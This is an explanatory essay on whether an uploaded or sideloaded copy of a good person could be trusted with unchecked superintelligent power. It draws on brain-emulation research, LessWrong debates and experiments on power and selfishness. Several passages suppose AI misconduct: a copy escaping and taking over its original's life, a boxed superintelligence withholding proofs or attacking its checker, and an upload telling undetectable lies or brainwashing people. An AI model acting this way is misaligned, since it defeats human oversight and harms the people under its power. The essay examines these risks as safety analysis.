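# Whether a copy of a good person could be trusted with great power, and what follows if not

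## What would it mean to upload or sideload a person, and what would count as a good outcome?

A mind upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer emulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and choose as that person would. Nobody has made one. Science fiction writers and philosophers have discussed the idea for decades, and in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published a technical roadmap for it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. A sideload is easier to make. It is a model of one person built from records of what they say and do, without copying the brain. People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in both because either could combine a human character with abilities that no human has had.

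Discussions of uploading often start from a thought experiment. Suppose that Alice is benevolent, meaning that in ordinary life she reliably cares about others and acts on it. She is also sensible, keeps her promises and admits mistakes. Engineers copy her mind into a computer, and the original, biological Alice may still be alive. The copy remembers her childhood and at first wants what she wants.

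Then the engineers run the copy at a hundred times human speed and duplicate it. A thousand copies at that speed do 100,000 years of work each calendar year. Some of that work goes into making the copies smarter, which makes them better at improving themselves further. Eventually the result is a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and no government, company or person can stop it, including the original Alice. Should everyone else be relieved that the engineers picked Alice?

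### Making an upload

Liu and Writer's script for an explanatory video, based on the 2008 roadmap, divides uploading into getting the information out of a brain, turning it into a program and running the program. The only scanning method that can now resolve every connection is destructive. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images alone would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

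To simulate a brain from its wiring diagram, researchers also need equations that govern when each neuron fires, and a strength for each synapse and a rule for how experience changes it. They would like to set these values from recordings of the same brain while it was alive. Preserved tissue can be imaged for years, but researchers can record from only a small share of the cells in a living mammal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a large brain will have to infer how its parts behave from how they look, a skill that has to be learned first on worms, fish and flies.

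How many Alices could run, and how fast, depends on how much computation each one needs. Liu and Writer report a common estimate of 10^15 operations a second, about what one high-end graphics processor could do in 2023. If that is right, a single data centre could run thousands of her. But they also calculate that a much more detailed model of each neuron would need 10^21 operations a second for a whole brain, nearly a thousand times what the fastest supercomputer of early 2023 could deliver.

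The order in which the obstacles are overcome also matters. Liu and Writer point out that if scanning is the last hard step, the first person scanned may soon exist in many copies, which is roughly Alice's situation. If interpreting the scans is the last hard step, scans of several people may already exist when someone solves it, and the first uploads would then be of different people.

### How far brain emulation has come

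Researchers have emulated insect brains, with qualifications. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Six months earlier the San Francisco company Eon Systems had released a video of a simulated fly brain steering a virtual body, and said that it had uploaded a fly. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest: the neurons are simplified, learning and hormones are largely missing, and the engineers chose by hand how the brain's signals move the body. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The best result so far came in October, when Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor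 behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a 172,433-neuron model into a simulated body without training it. It reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18% for a network in which each neuron had the same number of connections but to shuffled partners. Mammals are much further off. By 2025 the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre, and in a human sample of similar size researchers had fully checked 104 neurons. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have already simulated 86 billion neurons on a Chinese supercomputer, but they derived the wiring from MRI scans, which cannot show single synapses, so their model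 is the size of a human brain but does not copy any particular person's. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

### Making a sideload

The word "sideload" is usually credited to Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010). In the book, a dying man lies in a scanner while software uses images of his working brain to train a model to respond as he does, so that the model can help bring up his son. The term now also covers models trained only on records of a person's behaviour.

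To sideload Alice, engineers would gather her messages, diaries, recorded conversations and past decisions, and perhaps interview her for weeks. They would then take a model that had already learned about people in general from a large amount of text and train it further on Alice's records until it predicted what she would say or do next. Researchers already build crude versions of such models from interviews and surveys.

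*3. Uploading*, part of an essay series on AI and ethics posted to the forum LessWrong, treats the choice between this route and a brain scan as a technical detail, provided that the result is accurate enough. Zanichelli and colleagues think the choice matters a lot. They reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, and they call a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions even though the diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

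So a sideload is most likely to go wrong under distribution shift, a move into situations unlike those in which a mind's habits and values were formed. Alice's records show how she deals with neighbours, colleagues and bills, but not how she would act if she had a thousand copies of herself and nobody could refuse her. In that situation, the model's behaviour may depend more on what it learned about people in general than on what it learned about Alice.

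An upload, by contrast, can carry over the whole structure of a brain and still get a quantity wrong. When Minnick and colleagues simulated the fly's wiring exactly as they had read it, a smell activated 68% of the cells in a region that the fly uses for learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The activity also sustained itself after the smell had gone. To bring the response near the normal range, the researchers had to cut the output of one class of synapse to about 15% of its original value, which they could do because other laboratories had measured the response in healthy flies. A comparable error in an upload of Alice might leave her memories and vocabulary intact but change her temper or her appetite for risk. That is an extrapolation from insects, and a large error would presumably show at once as confusion or seizures, so the mild errors are the worrying ones. With a sideload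 the worry is almost the reverse, because its makers have trained it to pass for Alice in the very conversations her friends would use to check it.

### Three standards for a good outcome

People who argue about Alice often mean different things by a good outcome. The least demanding standard is that humanity survives. A stricter one is that the future is a good place to live. The strictest is that the future is close to the best possible.

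The copy of Alice might prevent every war and pandemic by watching everyone all the time. Then, still meaning well, it might gradually begin to correct people's diets, friendships and opinions, with no way for them to appeal. *3. Uploading* warns that even a very moral person might turn into "a micromanaging prescriptive autocrat". Humanity would survive in this future, but few of us would call it a good place to live.

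A gentler copy of Alice might cure diseases, end poverty and leave people to run their own affairs, but also, out of caution, permanently ban settlement beyond the solar system. Life in this future would be good. People who think the rest of the galaxy could have held vastly more happy lives will say it falls far short of the best possible future, while people who see no loss in lives that never begin will not be troubled by the ban. The case is serious because the ban is permanent. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, notes that digital people need not age or die and could keep a civilisation stable for a very long time, so an honest mistake by the first ruler might never be corrected.

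Karnofsky expects uploads, once they exist, to soon outnumber biological humans. If only uploads remained, even the answer to whether humanity had survived would depend on whether one counts them as human.

Much of the disagreement goes away once each side says what it would count as a good outcome. *3. Uploading* rates the chance of disaster from uploading, without aligned AI to police it, as higher than the chance from AI without uploading. But the disasters it describes are dictatorship, thought police and mind control, in which most people are alive but wretched. A reader who replies that Alice would never exterminate anybody makes a fair point about survival but doesn't address the outcomes the essay mainly warns about.

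### Faithful to Alice, good for Alice, good for everyone else

Three questions about the copy are also often confused. One is whether it is faithful, meaning that it thinks and chooses as Alice would. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of that. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington joined a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The virtual fly walked well enough without a fly brain. Minnick and colleagues guarded against being misled this way by training nothing and by running the shuffled network as a comparison. Nobody has devised an equivalent check for a human character. Zanichelli and colleagues list a complete personality and years of learning among the marks of a full copy, but they leave aside whether a person's character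 would survive the process.

A faithful copy may still be a disaster for Alice. Karnofsky describes a world where the only rule is that server owners may run whatever they like on their servers. An owner could force Alice's copy to work without end, experiment on it, or publish it for strangers to abuse. In his hopeful version, digital people have full legal rights, a prepaid contract to keep them running, and the power to have themselves switched off. This treatment matters for the copy's own sake only if the copy can feel anything, and Karnofsky argues that a sufficiently exact one could. If engineers replaced Alice's neurons one at a time with devices that send identical signals, her behaviour would never change, so she could never remark that her experience was fading. Philosophers dispute this argument, but the effect on everyone else does not depend on it, because a copy with no inner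 life could run the world just as firmly.

Alice's interests can also conflict with everyone else's. A commenter on *3. Uploading* suggested that if work on aligning AI were stuck, researchers might edit, monitor and control an uploaded human until it was safe. The commenter called the plan dystopian and would accept it only to save humanity. Such a copy might serve the public well while harming Alice terribly, and the more the researchers edited it, the less it would be her. The essay itself warns of the opposite case, in which uploading goes very well for the one person who wins the race to improve themselves and badly for nearly everyone else, including other uploads.

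Despite these worries, the idea still appeals to people who work on alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what some person or group wants it to pursue. For them, the group is usually humanity at large. When a company trains an uncopied AI, one that is not a copy of any particular person, nobody writes down its motives and nobody can yet identify them with confidence. Alice's motives seem to be known already, because her friends have watched her for forty years and people have practice judging human minds. Zanichelli and colleagues list this hope among the reasons for pursuing emulation, and *3. Uploading* reports that some writers on LessWrong see uploading as the only solution to the alignment problem.

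The essay argues that they have it backwards, and that only aligned AI could make uploading safe. It says that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's. That objection is strongest against a copy of someone chosen at random, and Alice was chosen because she does care. But her friends got to know her in a life where other people could say no to her, and the copy in the thought experiment no longer lives that life. Some who doubt that any person would pass such a test conclude that building AI safely must be hopeless too.

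## Why might a copy of a good person be safe?

Alice's friends trust her, but none of them could describe her goodness precisely enough for an engineer to build it into a machine. They might mention her honesty and patience, but they would probably forget how she weighs a promise against an emergency, or that she notices when a guest has gone quiet. The case for uploading her is that a faithful copy has whatever in her brain makes her kind, including the parts that nobody has noticed.

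Engineers who copied a good person would avoid two problems they face with other AI. They would not have to define what is good and risk leaving out something important. Nor would they have to train good motives by rewarding good behaviour, without knowing whether the system had become kind or had only learned to earn the reward. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, suggests that no definition may be adequate, because a person's values may be about as complicated as the mind that holds them. If so, the only exact way to find out what a person would want in a new situation is to run that person's mind.

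The copy would also start out with Alice's desire to stay good. If it knew that an upgrade might make it indifferent to other people, it would presumably refuse the upgrade or ask someone to watch it for changes. Whether it could keep this up while running at great speed and in long isolation is a separate problem.

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon described an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. Salamon's explanation was that existing psychology could help people choose whom to copy and design institutions where copies do well by behaving well. Fast copies could then keep watch over later, less humanlike AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman,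 Salamon added that emulation is not a stable resting point. That makes the favourable case easier to defend, because Alice's copy would only have to stay good long enough to help people build something better, not rule well for a million years.

### An existence proof and four claims

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a more intelligent agent can be aligned with a less intelligent one, in the sense of wanting what the other wants. The paper's example is an upload: if someone scanned a person's brain and ran the copy faster than the original, then for at least some people the two would want nearly the same things. The author expects that both versions of themselves would still care about preventing human extinction, protecting the same family and friends, and learning the answer to a famous open problem in computer science. But the author also wants to be personally involved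 in all this, and it is unclear how far the copy's involvement would satisfy the original.

This argument falls short of a proof, since nobody has made such a copy. The evidence is one person's prediction of how they would behave in circumstances that nobody has faced. The author predicts that they would not exploit the copy and that, as the copy, they would not scheme against the original. But the author concedes that an original who forced a copy to work constantly without reward might provoke it to break out and take over the original's life. Still, the claim is only that some suitable person exists, and it is quite believable that somebody alive today would have a loyal copy, at least at first. That does not tell anyone how to recognise such a person beforehand.

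The author then proposes that uploading is essentially the only example of such alignment, and distinguishes four claims. The sufficiency claims are about whether an upload would be aligned with its original, and the necessity claims are about whether anything else could be.

| Claim | What it asserts | How firmly the author holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical upload cares at least a little about its original. | Confidently |
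| Strong upload sufficiency | An upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of serving only what the original wanted before the scan. | As roughly true of some people but not all |
| Weak upload necessity | For a typical person, it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with her unless it is built around an emulation of her. | As a hypothesis, having seen no other convincing plan |
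| Strong upload necessity | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. | As reasonably plausible, with a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone |

Weak sufficiency is meant to hold even if the upload becomes so powerful that nobody can stop it. The author expects the upload of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person to protect its original, improve her life and try to make sure that no successor harms her. The author admits exceptions when the upload is mistreated. Someone could run it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. Torture could probably turn almost any upload against its original, which is an exception to strong sufficiency. The two minds would also have different experiences over time, and the upload would have to keep studying the original just to know what she now wanted. The author suspects that strong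 sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency, or in some cases into something worse.

The author illustrates weak necessity with an AI that learns what a woman, Alice, wants by watching her and takes her wants as its own goal. To serve her across very different tasks, the AI needs an ever more detailed model of her. The model can leave out how she bends her wrist when flossing, but the author expects that it would eventually amount to a full emulation. A commenter objected that any powerful AI dealing with Alice would come to model her accurately, whether or not it was on her side. The author replied that having a model of someone is different from consulting it to make decisions. That answers the objection, but it also implies that an accurate copy of Alice inside a machine protects nobody unless the copy is in charge.

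The necessity claims face harder counterexamples. Parents care about children who are not copies of them, though the author says parents partly create the agreement by shaping what their children value. Friends care about each other too, but the author thinks close friendship consists largely of each friend modelling the other in detail, which would support the theory. The author concedes more in the case of a thoroughly selfless altruist, since a copy of a like-minded friend might serve his wishes as well as his own copy would. The author also grants that a superintelligence could in principle do useful work without sharing anyone's values, if it were locked in a box and allowed only to supply mathematical proofs that a trusted program checks. But it might withhold some proofs to mislead its users, or attack the checker.

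Another commenter argued that the whole theory rests on a disputed view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. If there are facts about how to make a person's vague and conflicting wishes precise, and most people would never work them out, then an emulation of such a person might never work them out either, and a perfectly aligned successor would have to be something other than an emulation. The author answered that the plan needs only some uploads to succeed at this, and would give them plenty of time. I find no proof of either position in the exchange, and the author knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against the four claims.

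### What is missing is Alice's goodwill

Even if all four claims are true, they show only that Alice's copy would look after Alice, not that it would look after her neighbour Bob. *3. Uploading* bases its objection on this gap, and commenters on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gave examples. One had met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and had ancestors who already enjoyed religious freedom but emigrated to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. The commenter thought an AI perfectly aligned with either the executive or the ancestors would be as dangerous as a hostile machine.

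So the favourable case also assumes that Alice cares enough about other people for their own sake. If she does, copying should preserve this concern better than it preserves her indexical values, the ones that refer to herself, such as wanting to be safe, admired or in charge. After the copying, each Alice wants safety for a different person, but both still want Bob to recover from his illness and can pursue that together without conflict. The hardest part of the existence proof, getting a copy to put its original's interests alongside its own, therefore matters much less to Bob than to Alice.

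The necessity claims, however, count against copying only Alice. If strong upload necessity holds for Bob, then only an emulation of Bob can be perfectly aligned with him, and a copy of his kind neighbour Alice will always get some things wrong. The author seems content with this conclusion, since they do not believe in a single set of "human values" and argue only for aligning one AI with one person. They would upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. Anyone who wants to entrust the world to Alice's copy alone can use the author's sufficiency claims but has to reject strong necessity or accept an imperfect result.

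How imperfect a result we can accept depends on the goal. A little goodwill might be enough for humanity to survive, since keeping eight billion people alive would take almost none of the resources of a mind that controlled the solar system. The copy must also want people to run their own lives if the future is to be a good place to live. A commenter on the post feared that some uploads would use the resources of whole stars or galaxies to do terrible things, and that they would waste most of what those resources could achieve. The author shared the first fear but, writing "I'm trying not to die here," was less worried about losing 10 or 20% of the universe's potential.

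Choosing the right person would also be political. The same commenter pointed out that selecting for philosophical skill would produce a group with a much higher share of atheists than the public, and many people would object. The author says that, if uploaded early, they would probably try to fill the second batch with rationalists, members of the community around LessWrong. This suggests that the first people uploaded would have a large say in who came next.

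### Partial copies would come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, did not object to uploads themselves. In an old online exchange, he recalled that everyone at the workshops following the Singularity Summit wished uploads could come before other advanced AI, and he said that his colleagues would take accurate uploads if they could get them. But he worried that the neuroscience that makes uploading possible would probably first allow someone to build AI that uses the brain's methods without human emotions or a human upbringing.

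The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists a similar risk in *Whole brain emulation*, but adds that scientists would emulate simple animals first, which would give society some warning. Opponents of emulation research go further and argue that the field does net harm. They grant that a finished human upload would be aligned, or mostly aligned, with humanity, and that its risks would probably be worth taking, but they think the research is likely to stop before producing one.

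The opponents argue that a whole emulation requires many separate achievements and that progress on each will be gradual. A laboratory that can copy a whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could have copied a small piece of it some time earlier. Other people could then take that piece, or a mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it for power without caring whose mind it resembled. The opponents think extracting some of a brain's abilities is much easier than extracting all of its character. They estimate that solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem would leave the world worse off.

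The opponents think each way of avoiding this fails. If researchers left out the brain's learning rules, no one could steal them, but the resulting Alice could not form new memories or think anything through, and would be about as useful as a language model. If they filled the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, the copy might resemble Alice for thirty seconds, then become less like her over the following hours as its artificial learning rules took over. Researchers could also try to finish the work in secret, but the project would need to be very large, and keeping it secret for many years seems implausible.

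The most persuasive reply is that some kinds of emulation research would help brain-inspired AI less than others. A commenter on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* guessed that quite a few emulation projects would contribute little to it. Mapping the brain's wiring may be one of them. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a full wiring diagram might add little for people who want to imitate its learning. The same diagram could help a great deal in understanding the deeper regions that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion, which alignment researchers want to understand. Some opponents of emulation research partly accept this argument, and they also accept that an emulation project would have less to leak if somebody else had already worked out the brain's methods.

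Companies are now trying to build brain-inspired AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), investors valued one of them, Flourish, at $2.5 billion in June 2026. Flourish wants to build models that need much less energy than language models. Yudkowsky expected brain-inspired AI to emerge as a by-product of uploading, but Flourish is pursuing it directly. This makes his fear more credible, but it also means that stopping emulation research would prevent less than it once might have. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* sees a case for holding off on the underlying science until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea, but notes that neuroscience and imaging have many other uses, most of them good.

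### Safer than the alternative?

Many people who favour uploading claim only that Alice's copy would be safer than an equally powerful AI made by present methods, not that it would be safe. A common ranking puts a halt to the development of superintelligence first, uploads second and superintelligence made by machine learning last. How much this ranking supports trusting Alice's copy depends on how bad the last option is. Alice is certainly nicer than the future type of AI described in *Foom & Doom 2*, which predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, such an AI will not be even "slightly nice" and will pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

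A copy of a good person could be safer than a superintelligence that wasn't copied from anyone and still be too dangerous to trust. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the uncopied superintelligence had a 10% chance of leaving humanity alive and a copy of Alice had a 40% chance. Anyone forced to choose between them should choose the copy, but humanity would still have a 60% chance of dying out. Critics of uploading who accept that the copy is safer think that even a very kind person with enough power and time would eventually cause a catastrophe by accident, so uploads might gain the world only a few years. Their opponents answer that such a capable mind would also be far better at foreseeing accidents.

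Whether Alice's copy is safer than an indifferent AI may also depend on the standard. The copy looks better on survival, because Alice does not want everyone dead and the AI would not care. It is less clearly better at avoiding futures in which people are alive and miserable, because human rulers have often wanted to police people's beliefs, and an indifferent AI has no reason to. This is the worry about thought police in *3. Uploading*, and it makes the choice of person matter a great deal.

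*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment, disputes the ranking itself. Its author distinguishes how neurons respond from moment to moment from the rules by which they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment responses seem fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower rules are more delicate. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a single small genetic difference measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong learning rules could therefore alter Alice's character, as a mis-set synapse could, and the effect could be like taking a drug for years. The author thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane".

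By contrast, the author says, researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put far more effort into shaping and testing it. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because an upload is software too and its operators could record every simulated neuron. The second is stronger, because nobody has any experience of correcting an upload. The objection doesn't affect the strongest version of the case for safety, which assumes a faithful copy. But it does show that "safer than present AI" is a claim about copies that engineers could actually make, and those may not be faithful.

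Computing power and timing are also problems. The same author estimates that one detailed emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI processors and run at no more than about five times human speed. If each copy needed 20,000, a thousand copies of Alice would take 20 million, half of the assessment's projected world total for the end of 2026. They would do at most about 5,000 years of work each year, compared with 100,000 in the thought experiment. Liu and Writer's much lower estimate, roughly one processor per brain, would make the thought experiment feasible, but only if a far simpler model of a neuron is accurate enough. The author of the assessment also expects human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, well after AI that can match people, and thinks it would still take about a year with such AI helping.

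On those figures, uploads would arrive in time to matter only if governments had agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. The author roughly guesses a 10% chance that uploads are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that politics would permit a worldwide halt, which makes 1% for both. But a halt long enough to make an upload would also leave time for other approaches, and Alice would have to be better than the best of those, which is harder than being better than present AI. One commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* would use the time to work out how to settle deep philosophical questions reliably, and then build an AI adviser that is good at them. The commenter thought that uploading carefully selected people might be acceptable too, but found it much scarier, partly because power corrupts.

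## Would a good person stay good with power that nobody could check?

Everyone who vouches for Alice has known her only as someone other people could hold to account. If she lied to a friend, the friend might find out. If she bullied a colleague, he could complain, leave or warn other people, and she would feel ashamed. Some of her kindness may depend on these consequences, and nobody could catch a superintelligent upload of her in a lie, shame it or stop it.

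Alice may behave well because it benefits her, perhaps without realising that this is why. Her copy would then start behaving badly once it understood that nobody could retaliate. Or she may be sincerely kind but need an occasional rebuke to stay that way, in which case the copy would slowly get worse, probably without noticing. Even if the copy stayed kind, its judgement might suffer, because people at its mercy might not dare to say that a plan was hurting them. As long as Alice lives among equals, her friends can't tell which of these is true of her.

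### Byrnes's pessimist and optimist

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) debates whether honesty and helpfulness would collapse under an extreme imbalance of power, using an imagined pessimist and optimist to argue the two sides. Byrnes works on AI safety at Astera, which also employs people trying to build AI on the same principles as the human brain. Such AI is his main subject, but he thinks brain emulations would share the problem.

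He starts from a theory of two human drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when their friends suffer. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend is thinking about them, so being liked feels good and being blamed feels bad. He thinks sympathy alone would lead a very powerful mind to something like strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, because that would make them feel good. Approval produces pride, respect for norms and respect for what other people want, which restrain sympathy. A copy of Alice would have both drives, so her behavior would depend a lot on what happens to approval once nobody's disapproval can hurt her.

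The pessimist points out that people who want approval often want admiration. A superintelligence with that wish could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Humanity would survive, but few people would call the result good. The pessimist's other example is honesty. Byrnes considers himself more scrupulous than average, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the wish for approval can make people of roughly equal power cooperate, but it is useless beyond that.

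The optimist replies that people take pride in their virtues without expecting anything in return. Someone may try to act as Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would approve of, and no amount of power would help that person cheat, since there is nobody to brainwash into approving. The pessimist accepts this for the short run but thinks pride eventually needs real approval and blame, because people start behaving badly or strangely when they lack company or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who had great but not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and "stayed pretty sane and humble".

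The optimist adds that engineers could perhaps adjust whatever makes people need real contact. The pessimist doubts it. If a mind keeps learning from praise and blame, it will eventually meet new technologies that make those signals misleading. If it stops learning from them, its old lessons will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. The optimist leaves this problem aside and looks more closely at the honesty example. Byrnes hates the thought of someone catching him in a lie, even when that person wouldn't much mind. Yet annoying people in public hardly bothers him if he is confident he is right. If he were driven by fear of disapproval, we would expect the reverse. He seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct, which he would carry into any position.

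Byrnes tentatively concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that "it's not automatic" and depends on how a person acquired them. He imagines a man, Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have learned this pride from friends he admires, or he may have loved wine from the start, come to admire other enthusiasts, and then enjoyed being one of them. Byrnes thinks his own honesty began in the second way, with a strong dislike of feeling confused. He distrusts virtues learned for other people's approval, because it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

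Most of this is meant to help with designing AI, but it also suggests that Alice's friends should ask whether other people's unhappiness bothered her as a small child, before anybody praised her for helping, or whether she became kind in a family that admired kindness. The evidence for the theory is thin. It comes mainly from one scrupulous man examining himself, and Byrnes says that he may not be typical. He has also never had the kind of power in question. Nobody can brainwash an imaginary audience such as Jesus, but a person can gradually come to believe that Jesus would approve of what they already wanted to do, and plenty of rulers have been sure that God was on their side.

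### Taking money from people who cannot object

Experimenters have tested small versions of the question by giving people power over other people's pay. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of them randomly chosen as leaders. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' combined points by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which reduced the followers' combined points by 180. The followers had no say, and nobody learned who anyone's leader was.

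Leaders with one follower and no fourth option had an estimated 39% chance of making a selfish choice. The estimate was 61% for leaders with three followers and no fourth option, 59% for those with one follower and the fourth option, and 78% for those with three followers and the fourth option. Even the weakest leaders were anonymous and safe from retaliation, so they too had unchecked power, on a tiny scale. Most of them left their followers' money alone, which is mildly encouraging about people in general.

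In a second experiment, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this before the game began. They then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the 150-point option. The rest kept one follower and three options throughout. Among leaders who had earlier rejected the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

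Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a leader's satisfaction is

money received − θ(p) × max(x − n, 0).

Here x measures how far the leader tilts the split in their own favour, and n is the furthest tilt that other people would consider acceptable. The term θ(p) is how much each step beyond n hurts the leader's conscience, and the researchers assume that it shrinks as power, p, grows. If they are right, power weakens the conscience itself, including Alice's.

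But a conscience that never changed could also produce much of this result. Suppose a leader would feel 100 points' worth of guilt about cheating, however much they took. That leader would refuse 50 points and accept 150, without having become a worse person. Adding followers is a cleaner test, because the leader's gain stays at 50. When the researchers changed only the number of followers, the chance that a leader would be selfish in all five rounds rose from 20% to 25%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It rose to 39% when they added the 150-point option. The test with more followers is also imperfect, because three followers share the loss, and taking 20 points from each may feel less cruel than taking 60 from one.

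A later experiment supports this doubt. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 149 leaders at another European university, using the same payoffs in euros. About 25% of leaders with three options made a selfish choice, compared with 51% of those with four. Leaders with three followers were selfish about as often as those with one (36% and 39%), but they scored nearly 7 points lower on a test of principled moral reasoning, on which the average was 39. Having power over more people may therefore have weakened their moral reasoning without making their choices more selfish.

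Giurge and colleagues left out 14 leaders because their sessions, most with only two students, were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they put these leaders back in, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are. But in a session of two, the follower would also know who the leader was, so these leaders may have felt sympathy for a person they could see or feared what that person would think of them. Only fear would support the worry about Alice, and 14 leaders are too few to establish either motive.

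There is also evidence that total power over someone affects people's behavior differently from great power. Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, used a modified ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money to another. Offers fell as the recipients' power shrank, which one would expect if generosity depended on what the recipients could do. But when recipients had no power at all, offers rose, contrary to the recipients' expectations, because the people making them felt responsible for someone helpless.

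Compared with a superintelligent upload, all of humanity would be in the position of the helpless recipients. This laboratory result is the most hopeful one for Alice's copy, and it doesn't fit the simple slogan that power corrupts. But feeling responsible for helpless people can also lead someone to run their lives for them.

### Does good character protect anyone?

Careful selection can work only if good people respond to power differently from others. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that they do. The researchers measured the "moral identity" of 173 working adults and 102 students by asking how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous were to their sense of who they were.

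Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* reports that some of the students then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could take up to ten points from a pool shared with other people. Taking more points gave a better chance of winning a $100 lottery, but the lottery would be cancelled if the group took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5. In the survey of working adults, assertive people were more likely than passive people to admit cheating their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one.

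On this evidence, power would make Alice kinder, but the students in the lottery game had only remembered having power. Bendahan and colleagues object that this is not the same as having it, and that people asked to write such an essay may guess what the experimenter expects and write to match it. Greedy players also risked their own chance of the $100, so a student who took less may have been cautious as well as kind.

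Good character helped much less when Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real power over other people's money. Leaders who had scored as more honest on a personality questionnaire weeks earlier started out less selfish, but gaining power made them worse at about the same rate as everyone else. The two studies measured different virtues, and an experiment with only 72 leaders who gained power could have missed a modest protective effect. Even so, the study with real money at stake is the better guide, and it suggests that Alice would start out better than others but still get worse.

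Testosterone made more difference than honesty did. The researchers found that power increased selfishness more than twice as steeply in leaders with high levels in their saliva as in those with low levels. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that narcissism might explain this, with power producing a sense of entitlement mostly in people with high testosterone. An upload would have no glands, so its makers would have to decide how much testosterone its simulated brain received. Nobody knows whether a low setting would keep a copy modest, because a person's usual level may matter mainly through its effects on the brain over many years.

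Outside these experiments the findings conflict. In research reviewed by Scholl et al., some teams found that powerful people feel less compassion, while others found that they are more sensitive to other people's feelings. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a study of 53 senior managers in which those who most wanted to stand out were more abusive, while those who took pride in their team's success led better. These managers had real subordinates, but they weren't assigned their positions at random, so the study can't show whether power had changed them.

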